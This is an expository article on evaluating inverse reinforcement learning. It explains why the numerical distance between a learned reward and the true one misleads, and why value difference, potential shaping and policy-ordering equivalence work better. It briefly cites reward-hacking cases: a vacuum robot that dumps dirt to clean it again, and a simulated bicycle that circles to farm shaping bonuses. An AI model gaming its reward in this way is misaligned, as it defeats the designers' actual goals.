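# Comparing learned and true reward functions by the behaviour they produce

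## What does it mean for a learned reward to be close to the true one?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring the reward function behind the behaviour of a person, an animal or a machine. A reward function assigns a number to each situation, or to each action in a situation, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Researchers have used IRL to teach helicopters aerobatics from a pilot's flights, to predict taxi drivers' routes and to model how people pursue goals. Measuring how far the learned reward's numbers are from the true ones is an unreliable test of how good the learned reward is, and a fair amount of research has gone into finding a better one.

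### Decisions, policies and value

Most work on IRL describes the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step decisions. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines an MDP by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

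*On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin, 2012) tests several learning methods on a sailing problem. The state records the boat's position on a grid, the wind direction and the current tack. The actions are moves to the eight neighbouring cells, and the wind shifts at random between moves. Every reward is negative because it represents the time a move takes, and the sailor wants to reach the goal quickly.

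A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. To compare policies one needs a measure of how well each does over the long run, and the value function supplies it. The value of a state s under a policy π is the total reward that an agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

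Here s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, and 𝔼 is the average over all random outcomes. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes immediately, 9 if it comes one step later, and 8.1 if it comes two steps later. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state. An MDP can have several optimal policies, because two actions may be equally good, but they all have the same value function.

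The formula contains both a policy and a reward, so the same policy usually has different values under the true reward and a learned one. Any statement about a policy's value therefore needs to specify which reward was used to calculate it.

### From behaviour back to reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) starts from a reward function and searches for an optimal policy, typically by learning from sampled experience. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem an early formal treatment in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, where the observed behaviour is assumed to be optimal in a Markov decision process (MDP). They had two uses in mind, apprenticeship, in which a machine acquires a skill from somebody who has it, and science, in which an investigator wants to know what reward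 a natural system is optimising.

The observed agent is usually called the "expert" and the agent watching it the "learner". The expert's MDP is the environment in which the expert acted, together with the true reward. In the classical setting, the learner knows everything in this MDP except the reward, sees a set of the expert's trajectories (sequences of states and actions), and looks for a reward function that best explains them. Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2019) point out in *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Occlusion* that this problem has no unique answer, since infinitely many reward functions fit any given behaviour.

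The "true reward" is the reward function that we assume the expert is optimising. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assume only that the expert tries to optimise such a function, perhaps without succeeding. They remark that a driver's true reward might be "personal happiness", which is very hard to write as a function of the state of the road.

Reward functions can be hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng give the example of highway driving, where a driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the kerb and from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. A reward function must specify exactly how to trade these off against each other, and Abbeel and Ng did not believe they could do that, even though both were competent drivers. Writing a reward is non-trivial even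 for much simpler tasks, such as inserting a peg into a hole with only camera pixels as input (Gleave and Toyer, 2022).

Another shortcut would be to copy the expert's actions without learning a reward. Abbeel and Ng observe that retracing the expert's path fails on a highway because the traffic is different each time. A reward function describes the task more compactly than a list of moves, and a learner can use it to plan in states the expert never visited.

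The accuracy of a learned reward matters because engineers generally go on to optimise it, either by training a policy on it or by letting a planner use it to choose actions. Errors in the reward then become errors in the machine's behaviour. In a standard textbook example, a vacuum robot earns reward each time it cleans up dirt, so its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) describe another case in *Inverse Reward Design*. Designers check that a reward leads to the right behaviour in the training scenarios they thought of, but the agent then meets a new kind of terrain, where optimising the same reward may lead to behaviour that nobody wanted. Omissions are errors too, because an RL agent is indifferent to anything its reward function leaves out, as Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) emphasise in *Preferences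 Implicit in the State of the World*.

### Rewards as weighted sums

The space of all possible reward functions is enormous, so many IRL methods search a smaller one. They assume that one can get the reward by scoring the situation on k features, multiplying each score by a weight and adding up the results:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\phi_i(s,a)$$

Each feature φ measures something about a state and an action, and is often binary, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each weight w sets how much a feature counts and whether it raises or lowers the reward. If the learner knows the features in advance, it only has to find the list of weights, called the weight vector. This list can be very short. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (Shahryari and Doshi, 2017) models a drone guarding a corridor using two binary features, one for moving forward and one for making a U-turn.

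Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator had fifteen features, for the lane the car was in and the distance to the nearest car in that lane. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and their algorithm produced weights for each. Some of the weights for three of the styles were:

| Style | Collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nice": avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | −0.0767 | 0.0077 | 0.0078 | 0.0318 |
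| "Nasty": hit as many cars as possible | 0.2340 | 0.0092 | 0.0487 | 0.0576 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.0094 | −0.2765 | 0.8126 | −0.5099 |

The weights in these rows roughly reflect how each driver behaves. The weight on collisions changes sign between the first style and the second, and the third style puts nearly all its weight on lanes. But Abbeel and Ng proved a guarantee only about performance, not about the weights. Under their assumptions, the algorithm finds a policy that does nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward, whether or not it recovers that reward.

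The proof uses the fact that if the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's value is the same weighted sum of its expected discounted feature totals. Let μ(π) be the vector of these totals for a policy π. One entry might be the time spent in the right lane, with later moments counting for less. If w is the vector of weights, the policy's value, averaged over starting states, is w · μ(π). Two policies with the same feature totals therefore have the same value, whatever the weights are.

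Abbeel and Ng note that the linear assumption loses no generality if every pair of state and action has its own feature, because a weighted sum can then express any reward function. The learner must then find a weight for every pair. A short list of features leaves fewer weights to find, but it works only if the right features were chosen. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) still uses the assumption in a theoretical result, where the true return of a trajectory is taken to be linear in a vector of features.

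### What to compare

Suppose an experimenter knows the true reward, as in a simulation where the experimenter wrote it, and a learner infers a reward from the expert's behaviour. The experimenter could compare the two rewards, the actions they lead to, or the value of those actions.

The simplest method is to compare the rewards directly, by subtracting one function or weight vector from the other and measuring the size of the difference. This is usually measured by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Shahryari and Doshi decline to use this comparison because two drastically different reward functions can lead to very similar policies. Arora and Doshi add that rewards which agree almost everywhere can produce considerably different behaviour.

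One way to compare a learned reward with the true one is to find the best policy for the learned reward and calculate the percentage of states in which its action matches the expert's. This percentage is easy to understand, but Arora and Doshi reject it because states differ in importance. One wrong action in a crucial state can ruin the task while barely changing the percentage. For example, a delivery robot might work in a building that a map divides into 200 cells, and have to turn through a doorway from one of them. A policy that differs from the expert's only in that cell matches it in 99.5 percent of states but never delivers the parcel.

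Ratia and colleagues tested three learning algorithms on the sailing problem, each with three ways of computing a derivative. For every combination, they recorded the share of states in which the learned policy matched the expert's and the true reward that the learned policy earned, averaged over ten runs. The expert's score was −11.76.

| Learner | States matching the expert | True reward earned |
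|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, approximate derivative | 93.91% | −11.76 |
| Policy matching, one-step derivative | 93.91% | −416.44 |
| Multiplicative weights, approximate derivative | 85.43% | −395.45 |

The count does not distinguish the first two learners, yet one equals the expert and the other does about 35 times worse. The third matches the expert in far fewer states than the second but earns slightly more reward than it. Ratia and colleagues trace most of the lost reward to a small number of wrong actions, in which the boat sailed into the wind. The true reward gives that feature a weight of −100,000, while no other feature has a weight below −4, so this one penalty accounts for much of the gap. A task with milder penalties would show a smaller gap, but the count would still not reflect it.

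The first row also shows an error in the opposite direction. That learner chose a different action from the expert in about 6 percent of states, but its score showed no loss. Ratia and colleagues note that some states have more than one optimal action, and counting matches penalizes the learner for choosing a different one from the expert.

Arora and Doshi conclude that one should compare values by running the learned policy in the expert's MDP and measuring how far its value under the true reward falls short of the expert's. They call the shortfall inverse learning error, a measure that Shahryari and Doshi credit to Choi and Kim. It weights each mistake by how much value the mistake loses. Computing it requires knowing the true reward, which largely confines the measure to test problems. In Abbeel and Ng's experiments with driving styles, a human had supplied the demonstrations and nobody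 had written down a true reward, so they could not report how well the learned policies scored by it.

Comparing rewards directly is still useful for some purposes. A biologist who wants to know what an animal is after cares about the reward itself, so a policy that imitates the animal well is not enough. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes learning a reward from producing an apprentice that performs well. It measures the apprentice's performance by regret, which is how much less expected true return the apprentice gets than the best available policy. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses both how far the learner's distribution of trajectories diverges from the expert's and how large the error in the reward's parameters is.

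### Three exits

A very small example is enough to put the measures to work. An agent stands in a room with three exits, A, B and C. It makes one decision, leaves by the exit it has chosen, and the episode ends, so discounting plays no part. There is one feature for each exit, equal to 1 if the agent takes that exit and 0 otherwise, which means that the weight on an exit is simply the reward for leaving by it. Two learners have each returned a weight vector, F and N:

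| | Exit A | Exit B | Exit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Learned reward F | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Learned reward N | 9 | 9.5 | 0 |

F has the first weight exactly right and the other two badly wrong: it is 8 too low on exit B and 5 too high on exit C. Its Euclidean distance from the true weights is

$$\sqrt{0^2 + 8^2 + 5^2} = \sqrt{89} \approx 9.43$$

N is 1 too low on exit A, 1.5 too high on exit B, and correct on exit C, which gives

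$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1.5^2 + 0^2} = \sqrt{3.25} \approx 1.80$$

By this measure, N is more than five times closer to the true reward. N is also closer if we add up the absolute errors instead of squaring them, which gives 13 for F and 2.5 for N. Now suppose an engineer has to install one of the two in a robot that will walk up to the exits and pick the one with the highest reward. Which one should the engineer install?

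## Why can very different rewards produce the same behaviour?

The engineer should install F, even though it has the larger numerical error. A robot that follows F leaves by exit A, because 10 is the largest of F's three numbers, and A is also the best exit by the true reward. A robot that follows N leaves by exit B, because 9.5 is more than 9, and earns a true reward of 8 instead of 10.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011) reports the same reversal in the Tiger problem. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one of them, and can open either door or listen. The problem is partially observable because the agent cannot see where the tiger is, and listening identifies the tiger's side correctly with probability 0.85. The true reward is −1 for listening, 10 for opening the correct door and −100 for opening the tiger's door.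 The paper compares this reward with two others, R₁ and R₂. The last column gives the value of each reward's optimal policy, measured by the true reward.

| Reward | Listen | Correct door | Tiger's door | Distance from true reward | True value of its optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | −1 | 10 | −100 | 0 | 1.93 |
| R₁ | −1 | 5.68 | −100 | 6.10 | 1.93 |
| R₂ | 3.05 | 10 | −100 | 5.73 | 1.02 |

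A reward function for this problem has six entries, one for each of the three actions in each of the two positions of the tiger. R₁ is 4.32 too low in the two entries for opening the correct door, so its distance from the true reward is √2 × 4.32 = 6.11 (the printed 6.10 differs only by rounding). R₂ is 4.05 too high in the two entries for listening, so its distance is √2 × 4.05 = 5.73. R₂ is closer to the true reward, but R₁ has exactly the same optimal policy as the true reward. R₂ rewards the agent for listening, which the true reward penalises, and its optimal policy is worth only about half as much as the expert's.

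Choi and Kim's algorithm originally produced R₁ with a reward of zero for listening. They then changed its values, in a way known to preserve optimal policies, so that listening had a reward of −1 again. Several kinds of change preserve the optimal policies of any reward, while others preserve them for one reward but would alter them for another.

### Changing the scale

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies the value of every policy by that number, so the best policy stays the best. If we multiply the true weights in the three-exit example by 100, we get (1000, 800, 0). The Euclidean distance from the original weights is about 1,268, but the robot still leaves by exit A.

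Two rewards can also be close together and produce opposite behaviour. Dividing the true weights by 1,000 gives (0.01, 0.008, 0), and then reversing the signs gives (−0.01, −0.008, 0). These two vectors are only 0.026 apart, but the first sends the robot to exit A, the best exit, and the second sends it to exit C, the worst. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows that this holds in general. Two rewards can be arbitrarily far apart and rank all policies identically, or arbitrarily close and rank them in opposite orders. The distance between the raw numbers therefore means little until the scale is fixed.

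### Potential shaping

Engineers often add extra rewards to help an agent learn faster, but this can go wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that receives a reward of 100 for reaching a goal and −1 for each move, with no discounting. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal, a move forward gives 2 and a move back still gives −1. The bicycle then gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it can gain more than 100 by repeating this indefinitely. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) reported a similar problem in practice. Their simulated bicycle rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius because they had rewarded it for driving towards the goal and not penalised it for driving away.

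The remedy is to charge for moving back whatever the agent received for moving forward. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked this out in 1999. They assign each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add to the reward for each move the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the present one:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The reward here may depend on the state, the action and the next state s′. In Klassen's example, the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal until the last. A move forward still gives a reward of 2, but a move back now gives −4. Going forward and then back gives a total of −2, the same as before the designer's change.

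The proof that this never changes the optimal policy takes only a few lines. Take any trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the discounted extra rewards along it:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big] + \big[\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2)\big] + \cdots$$

Over T steps, each potential between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only −Φ(s₀) and γᵀΦ(s_T) remain (a telescoping sum). The second term shrinks to zero as T grows if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Shaping therefore changes the return of every trajectory from s₀ by −Φ(s₀). The policy does not affect where the agent starts, as *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) notes, so all policies gain or lose the same amount and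 their ranking does not change. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also proves the converse, that shaping is the only change to a reward that shifts the return of every trajectory from a given state by the same constant.

A small example shows how much the rewards can change. An agent chooses between two rooms and then exits the one it entered, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The potentials are 4 for the start, −20 for the left room, 30 for the right room and 0 for the end.

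| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to left room | 0 | −22 |
| Left room to end | 10 | 30 |
| Start to right room | 0 | 23 |
| Right room to end | 8 | −22 |

Under the original reward, going left is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and going right is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. Under the shaped reward, going left is worth −22 + 0.9 × 30 = 5 and going right is worth 23 − 0.9 × 22 = 3.2. Shaping lowers both values by 4, the potential of the start. Someone who read only the first step in the shaped column would expect the agent to go right.

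### When adding a constant is not harmless

Adding a constant c to every reward does not change the agent's behaviour if the agent acts for ever, because this adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy. The same is true if every episode has the same fixed length. In the three-exit example, the agent always makes exactly one decision, so adding 100 to all three weights does not change what it does.

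Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy when the agent controls how long the episode lasts. Suppose an agent with discount factor γ = 0.9 can either leave a room, which earns 5 and ends the episode, or wait, which earns 0. The best policy is to leave immediately. If we add 1 to both rewards, leaving earns 6, but waiting earns 1 at every step. Waiting forever is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the best policy is never to leave.

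This does not contradict the theorem about shaping. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) treats adding a constant c to the reward as a special case of shaping, in which every state has the same potential, −c/(1 − γ). But *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) allows for terminal states and requires their potential to be zero. If the room has potential −10 and the end has potential 0, waiting earns 1 as before, but leaving earns 5 + 10 = 15. The extra 10 is the value of all the bonuses the agent will miss by leaving. Waiting for ever is worth 10, so the agent still prefers to leave, as it did under the original reward.

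### Moving reward between outcomes

If the reward depends on the next state, and the next state is partly random, one can raise the reward for one outcome and lower it for another without changing the expected reward. Suppose an action leads to a dry path or a muddy path with equal probability, and the reward is 4 in either case. Changing the rewards to 10 for the dry path and −2 for the muddy one keeps the expected reward at 4, so the value of every policy is unchanged. Skalse and Abate call this kind of change S′-redistribution, after the symbol for the next state.

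A transition with zero probability contributes nothing to the expectation, so its reward can be any number. A learned reward might assign a million to walking through a wall without affecting the behaviour of a robot that cannot do it. Redistribution, in contrast, depends on the transition probabilities. If the dry path became nine times as likely as the muddy one, the altered rewards would average 8.8 instead of 4. Redistribution also requires a reward that depends on the next state, not only on the state and the action.

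### Features that always occur together

Different weight vectors can also define the same reward. Suppose that every road in a driving simulator has either both a kerb and a cycle lane or neither. A weight of −3 on kerbs and −2 on cycle lanes then gives the same reward everywhere in the simulator as a weight of −10 on kerbs and +5 on cycle lanes, because both pairs add up to −5. The two vectors are 9.9 apart. A reader of the second vector would conclude that the driver likes cycle lanes, and no amount of driving in this simulator could show whether that is right.

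A policy's value is the dot product of its feature totals μ(π) and the reward weights w. Two weight vectors w and w′ give every policy the same value whenever (w′ − w) · μ(π) = 0 for every policy π. The simplest case is when features always occur together. The condition can also hold because the effects of the weight differences cancel out across many features, which is hard to spot from a list of weights.

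### Slack, and the set of rewards that fit a policy

F works in the three-exit example because an optimal action stays optimal until another action overtakes it. Exit A leads exit B by 2 and exit C by 10. F lowers B by 8, which increases A's lead over B, and raises C by 5, which halves A's lead over C. The changes above don't explain why F works, because no scale factor or constant turns (10, 8, 0) into (10, 0, 5).

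R₁ in the Tiger problem also relies on slack. Its rewards for listening and for opening the tiger's door equal the true ones, but its reward for opening the correct door is 5.68 instead of 10, so the difference can't come from a change of scale or potential. The lower reward is still large enough for the same policy to be best.

Suppose we know only that no reward is wrong by more than ε. In a single decision, the best action is certain to stay the best if it leads by more than 2ε, since its own reward can fall by ε while a rival's rises by ε. In a longer problem, the errors accumulate and can change an action's long-run value by up to ε/(1 − γ), so the lead in long-run value has to exceed 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, a lead of 2 guarantees that the best action stays the best only if the errors are below 0.1. F's errors are far larger than any such guarantee allows, but F still produces the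 same behaviour because of where those errors occur.

Ng and Russell described the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In the form that Choi and Kim use, with rewards for states and actions, a policy π is optimal if and only if

$$R^{\pi} - R^{a} + \gamma\,(T^{\pi} - T^{a})(I - \gamma T^{\pi})^{-1}R^{\pi} \;\geq\; 0 \quad \text{for every action } a$$

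Here R^π lists, for each state, the reward for the action that π chooses there, and R^a lists the reward for taking action a instead. T^π and T^a are the matching tables of transition probabilities, and I is the identity matrix. (I − γT^π)⁻¹R^π is the value function V^π in matrix form. For each state, the inequality adds the immediate gain from following π instead of a to the discounted gain from ending up in better states. If the total is never negative, no single departure from π increases the expected return, which is enough to make π optimal.

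For a policy that leaves by exit A, the inequality reduces to two conditions, that A's weight is at least B's and that it is at least C's. The true reward and F meet both conditions, but N fails the first. The vector (0, 0, 0) also meets both. The zero reward satisfies the inequality for every policy in every environment, because no policy can earn more than another under it, so it is a valid but useless explanation of any behaviour.

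The set also contains every positive multiple of any reward in it, and the sum of any two. An algorithm that returns a single reward therefore has to select one, and the result can reflect the preferences of the algorithm's designers as much as the expert's behaviour. Choi and Kim, for instance, look for a reward that separates the expert's actions from the alternatives by a wide total margin and has few non-zero entries. This is why their algorithm gave listening a reward of zero in the Tiger problem, when the true reward was −1.

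Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out that even perfect information about an expert's optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. For experts who act with some randomness, they narrow down the reward using demonstrations under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. *Offline Inverse RL* instead treats the whole set of rewards that fit the expert's behaviour, the "feasible reward set", as the target.

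### Same best policy, or same ranking of policies

Two rewards can have the same best policy but rank all the others differently. Suppose the true reward ranks three exits A, B, C from best to worst, and another reward, F, ranks them A, C, B. A robot that can always reach exit A will go there under either reward. If someone locks exit A, the robot will go to B under the true reward and to C under F.

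Skalse and Abate therefore distinguish rewards that have the same optimal policies from rewards that have the same policy ordering, meaning they rank every pair of policies the same way. The second condition implies the first. They prove that, in a given environment with finitely many states and actions where the agent can reach every state, two rewards have the same policy ordering if and only if one can be turned into the other by potential shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues restate this theorem as Proposition 1 of *STARC*.

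Shaping shifts all policy values equally, scaling multiplies them by the same positive number, and redistribution leaves them unchanged, so all three preserve the ranking of policies. The more surprising half of the theorem is that no other change does. For example, the weights (10, 8, 0) and (10, 2, 0) both rank the exits A, B, C, but they rank some random policies differently. A policy that tosses a coin between A and C is worth 5 under both rewards, while leaving by B is worth 8 under the first and 2 under the second, so exit B ranks above the coin toss under the first reward and below it under the second. To preserve the ranking of all such mixtures, a change has to preserve the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. The same result holds in expected utility theory, where preferences between lotteries fix a person's utilities up to a positive scale factor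 and a constant.

In the Tiger problem too, R₁ has the right optimal policy but ranks some other policies wrongly. Suppose a policy sometimes opens a door and picks the correct one 92 percent of the time. Under the true reward, each opening gives 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 100 = 1.2 on average, while listening gives −1, so this policy is better than one that listens for ever. Under R₁, each opening gives 0.92 × 5.68 − 0.08 × 100 = −2.8 on average, which is worse than listening, so the ranking of the two policies is reversed.

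The changes that preserve only the optimal policies form a much larger class. Skalse and Abate describe it with a function ψ, which gives each state any new optimal value one likes. A reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as R₁ if some ψ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\psi(S')\big] \leq \psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. In the three-exit example, this means choosing a number for exit A and then any smaller numbers at all for B and C. The rule places no other limit on how bad the bad options look.

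Whether such a change is safe depends on the original reward. Adding (0, −8, 5) to the true weights gives F and does no harm, but adding the same numbers to (6, 0, 4) gives (6, −8, 9) and switches the robot from A to C. Shaping, by contrast, is harmless whatever the original reward is. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that if adding a fixed term preserves the optimal policies of every possible reward, it also preserves how each reward orders all policies.

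The kind of equivalence an engineer needs depends on how they will use the reward. Finding an optimal policy in the same environment requires only the first kind. But Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues observe that engineers often use reinforcement learning algorithms that aren't guaranteed to find the best policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the whole ordering of policies. For example, an algorithm that settles on the second-best exit under F ends up with the worst one under the true reward.

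The learner can also infer more from some kinds of behaviour than others. An expert who always chooses the best action reveals nothing about the order of the rest, but one who makes occasional mistakes can reveal more about it, provided that worse mistakes are rarer. A common model of this is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's long-run value and β sets how reliably the expert picks good actions. With β = 1, an expert with the true weights (10, 8, 0) leaves by exit B about 12 percent of the time, while an expert with F's weights almost never does, so enough observations would rule F out. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that a learner who assumes this model is guaranteed to recover the correct policy ordering if the expert behaves that way. That is a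 strong assumption to make about people, whose mistakes have many causes besides a small difference in value.

Once we know which changes to a reward are harmless, we could try to undo them before measuring the distance between two rewards. Choi and Kim considered taking the smallest distance over all harmless changes, but there are infinitely many, so they compared values instead. Later researchers developed the idea into canonicalisation, which replaces each reward with a standard equivalent before measuring the distance.

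### Small errors near a tie

An error in the learned reward leaves the best action unchanged only if that action still scores higher than the alternatives, and its lead can be arbitrarily small. Suppose the true weights are (10, 9.99, 0) and a learner returns (9.99, 10, 0). The two vectors are about 0.014 apart, but the robot leaves by exit B instead of exit A. If the task contains many decisions like this, a learned reward can be almost exactly right and still produce a policy that differs from the expert's in most states.

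*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using* (2025) calls this all-or-nothing choice of the highest number "brittle" and notes that Boltzmann random choice smooths it out. With β = 1, the same error in the weights moves the probability of choosing exit A from just above one half to just below it.

Switching from A to B loses only 0.01 of true reward, so a change of action near a tie often matters little. If no reward is wrong by more than ε, the policy that is optimal for the learned reward loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) of true value. This guarantee weakens quickly as γ approaches 1. For example, the agent described earlier can leave a room for 5 or wait for 0. If γ is 0.999 and the learned reward for waiting is 0.01 instead of 0, waiting for ever appears to be worth 0.01/0.001 = 10, which is more than leaving. The agent therefore stays in the room and receives no true reward.

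## How is the value difference computed, and what has it shown?

The errors in the last two examples were the same size, but one reduced true reward by 0.01 and the other by the full 5. The value difference distinguishes the two cases because it is measured in units of true reward.

Write π_E for the expert's policy and π̂ for the policy that is optimal under the learned reward. Arora and Doshi define the inverse learning error (ILE) as

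$$\mathrm{ILE} = \big\lVert V^{\pi_E} - V^{\hat\pi} \big\rVert_p$$

Both value functions use the true reward and the transition probabilities of the expert's MDP. A value function has one number for each state, so subtracting one from the other gives a loss for each starting state. The norm ‖·‖_p combines these losses into a single number. With p = 1 it is the sum of the absolute losses, with p = 2 it is the Euclidean length, and with p = ∞ it is the largest loss.

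### Solve, evaluate, subtract

The first step is to replace the true reward in the expert's MDP with the learned one and solve for the optimal policy. In small problems, value iteration can find this policy. It starts with a guess at the value of every state, then repeatedly replaces each guess with the highest available sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state, until the values converge.

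The second step is to compute the value of both policies under the true reward. This needs no search, because the values of a fixed policy solve a set of linear equations. Subtracting one value from the other gives the value difference.

The three-exit example has one state, so the norm makes no difference:

| Learned reward | Distance from true weights | Exit chosen | True reward earned | Value difference |
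|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 9.43 | A | 10 | 0 |
| N | 1.80 | B | 8 | 2 (20% of the optimum) |

The second step uses the true reward because the learned reward, N, would give a misleading result. Under N, the expert's exit is worth 9 and the robot's exit, B, is worth 9.5, so the expert would appear to lose 0.5. That figure measures only how strongly N favours exit B, so it doesn't show how much true reward the robot loses by choosing it. Choi and Kim also calculate the difference under the learned reward, as a separate check. If it is zero, the expert's policy is optimal for the learned reward, which is what their algorithm is supposed to achieve.

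The first step is also ambiguous, because a learned reward can have several optimal policies. Under the weights (0, 0, 0), every exit is optimal, and the value difference is 0, 2 or 10 depending on which exit the solver returns. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolve this by using the worst of the learned reward's optimal policies, so the zero reward would score 10. This convention seems safer because we don't know how another planner will break ties.

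When the expert's policy is optimal, the value difference equals regret and can't be negative. Real experts make mistakes, so the learned policy can outperform them and make the difference negative. The Boltzmann expert from the three-exit example sometimes leaves by exit B and earns 9.76 on average, while a robot with reward F always earns 10, so the difference is −0.24. Choi and Kim take the absolute value, which would record this improvement as an error of 0.24. Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, compute their "expected value difference" by plain subtraction, so an improvement would stay negative.

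### Which states count

Papers that report a value difference often average over different starting states. Suppose a warehouse robot can start from any of 100 cells, and the expert's policy has a value of 10 from each. The learned policy does equally well from 96 of them, but from the other four, which make up a side room, it never finds the door and earns nothing. Averaged over all 100 cells, the value difference is 0.4. If the robot always starts at the loading bay, from which neither policy enters the side room, the difference is zero.

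| What is measured | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from the usual start | 10 − 10 | 0 |
| Total loss over all cells, as a share of the expert's total | 40 / 1,000 | 4% |
| Loss from the worst cell | 10 − 0 | 10 |

Choi and Kim use a version of the calculation in the first row. Their agents cannot see which state they are in, so Choi and Kim take the value at the initial belief, which is the set of probabilities the agent gives to the possible states before it acts. Levine and colleagues also compare expected discounted returns, and repeat each test in eight random environments.

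Arora and colleagues use the second row, dividing the sum of the absolute losses over all states by the sum of the expert's absolute values. Every state has the same weight, including states the expert would never enter. The result also depends on how finely the designer divides the map. If the designer cut the side room into forty small cells and left the rest alone, the loss would rise from 4 to about 29 percent with no change in what the robot does.

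*On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) uses the measure in the third row, the largest loss over all starting states. This suits a proof, since a bound on the largest loss also covers every starting state and every average over them. It is a harsh summary of an experiment, because the worst starting state alone determines the result.

One can also average the value difference over possible rewards. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir combine prior knowledge with the expert's actions to derive a probability distribution over reward functions. In Bayesian work of this kind, the value difference is usually called "policy loss". Each reward in the distribution gives its own loss for a candidate policy, and the natural goal is to minimise the average of these losses. A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards,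 so its average value over the distribution equals its value under the average reward. The policy that is optimal for the average reward therefore has the smallest expected loss.

Dividing by the expert's value removes the effect of scale. If we multiply the true weights in the three-exit example by 100, N's loss rises from 2 to 200 but is still 20 percent of the optimum. Division does not remove the effect of adding a constant. Adding 100 to each true weight leaves the robot's problem unchanged, but the loss becomes 2 out of 110, or 1.8 percent. The percentage can also exceed 100. In the sailing problem, the expert scores −11.76 and the second learner scores −416.44, a loss of about 3,440 percent. Normalised losses from two different tasks are therefore hard to compare unless a reward of zero means the same thing in both.

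### From errors in the reward to lost value

A small numerical error on a known scale does limit the damage. Write R for the true reward and R̂ for the learned one, and suppose they differ by at most ε for every state and action. A subscript on V shows which reward we use. The loss from any state splits into three parts:

$$V_R^{\pi_E} - V_R^{\hat\pi} = \big(V_R^{\pi_E} - V_{\hat R}^{\pi_E}\big) + \big(V_{\hat R}^{\pi_E} - V_{\hat R}^{\hat\pi}\big) + \big(V_{\hat R}^{\hat\pi} - V_R^{\hat\pi}\big)$$

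The first bracket holds the expert's policy fixed and changes only the reward. The two rewards differ by at most ε at each step, so the bracket is at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which is ε/(1 − γ). The third bracket does the same for the learned policy and has the same limit. The middle bracket cannot be positive, because π̂ is the best policy under R̂. Hence

$$V_R^{\pi_E} - V_R^{\hat\pi} \;\leq\; \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

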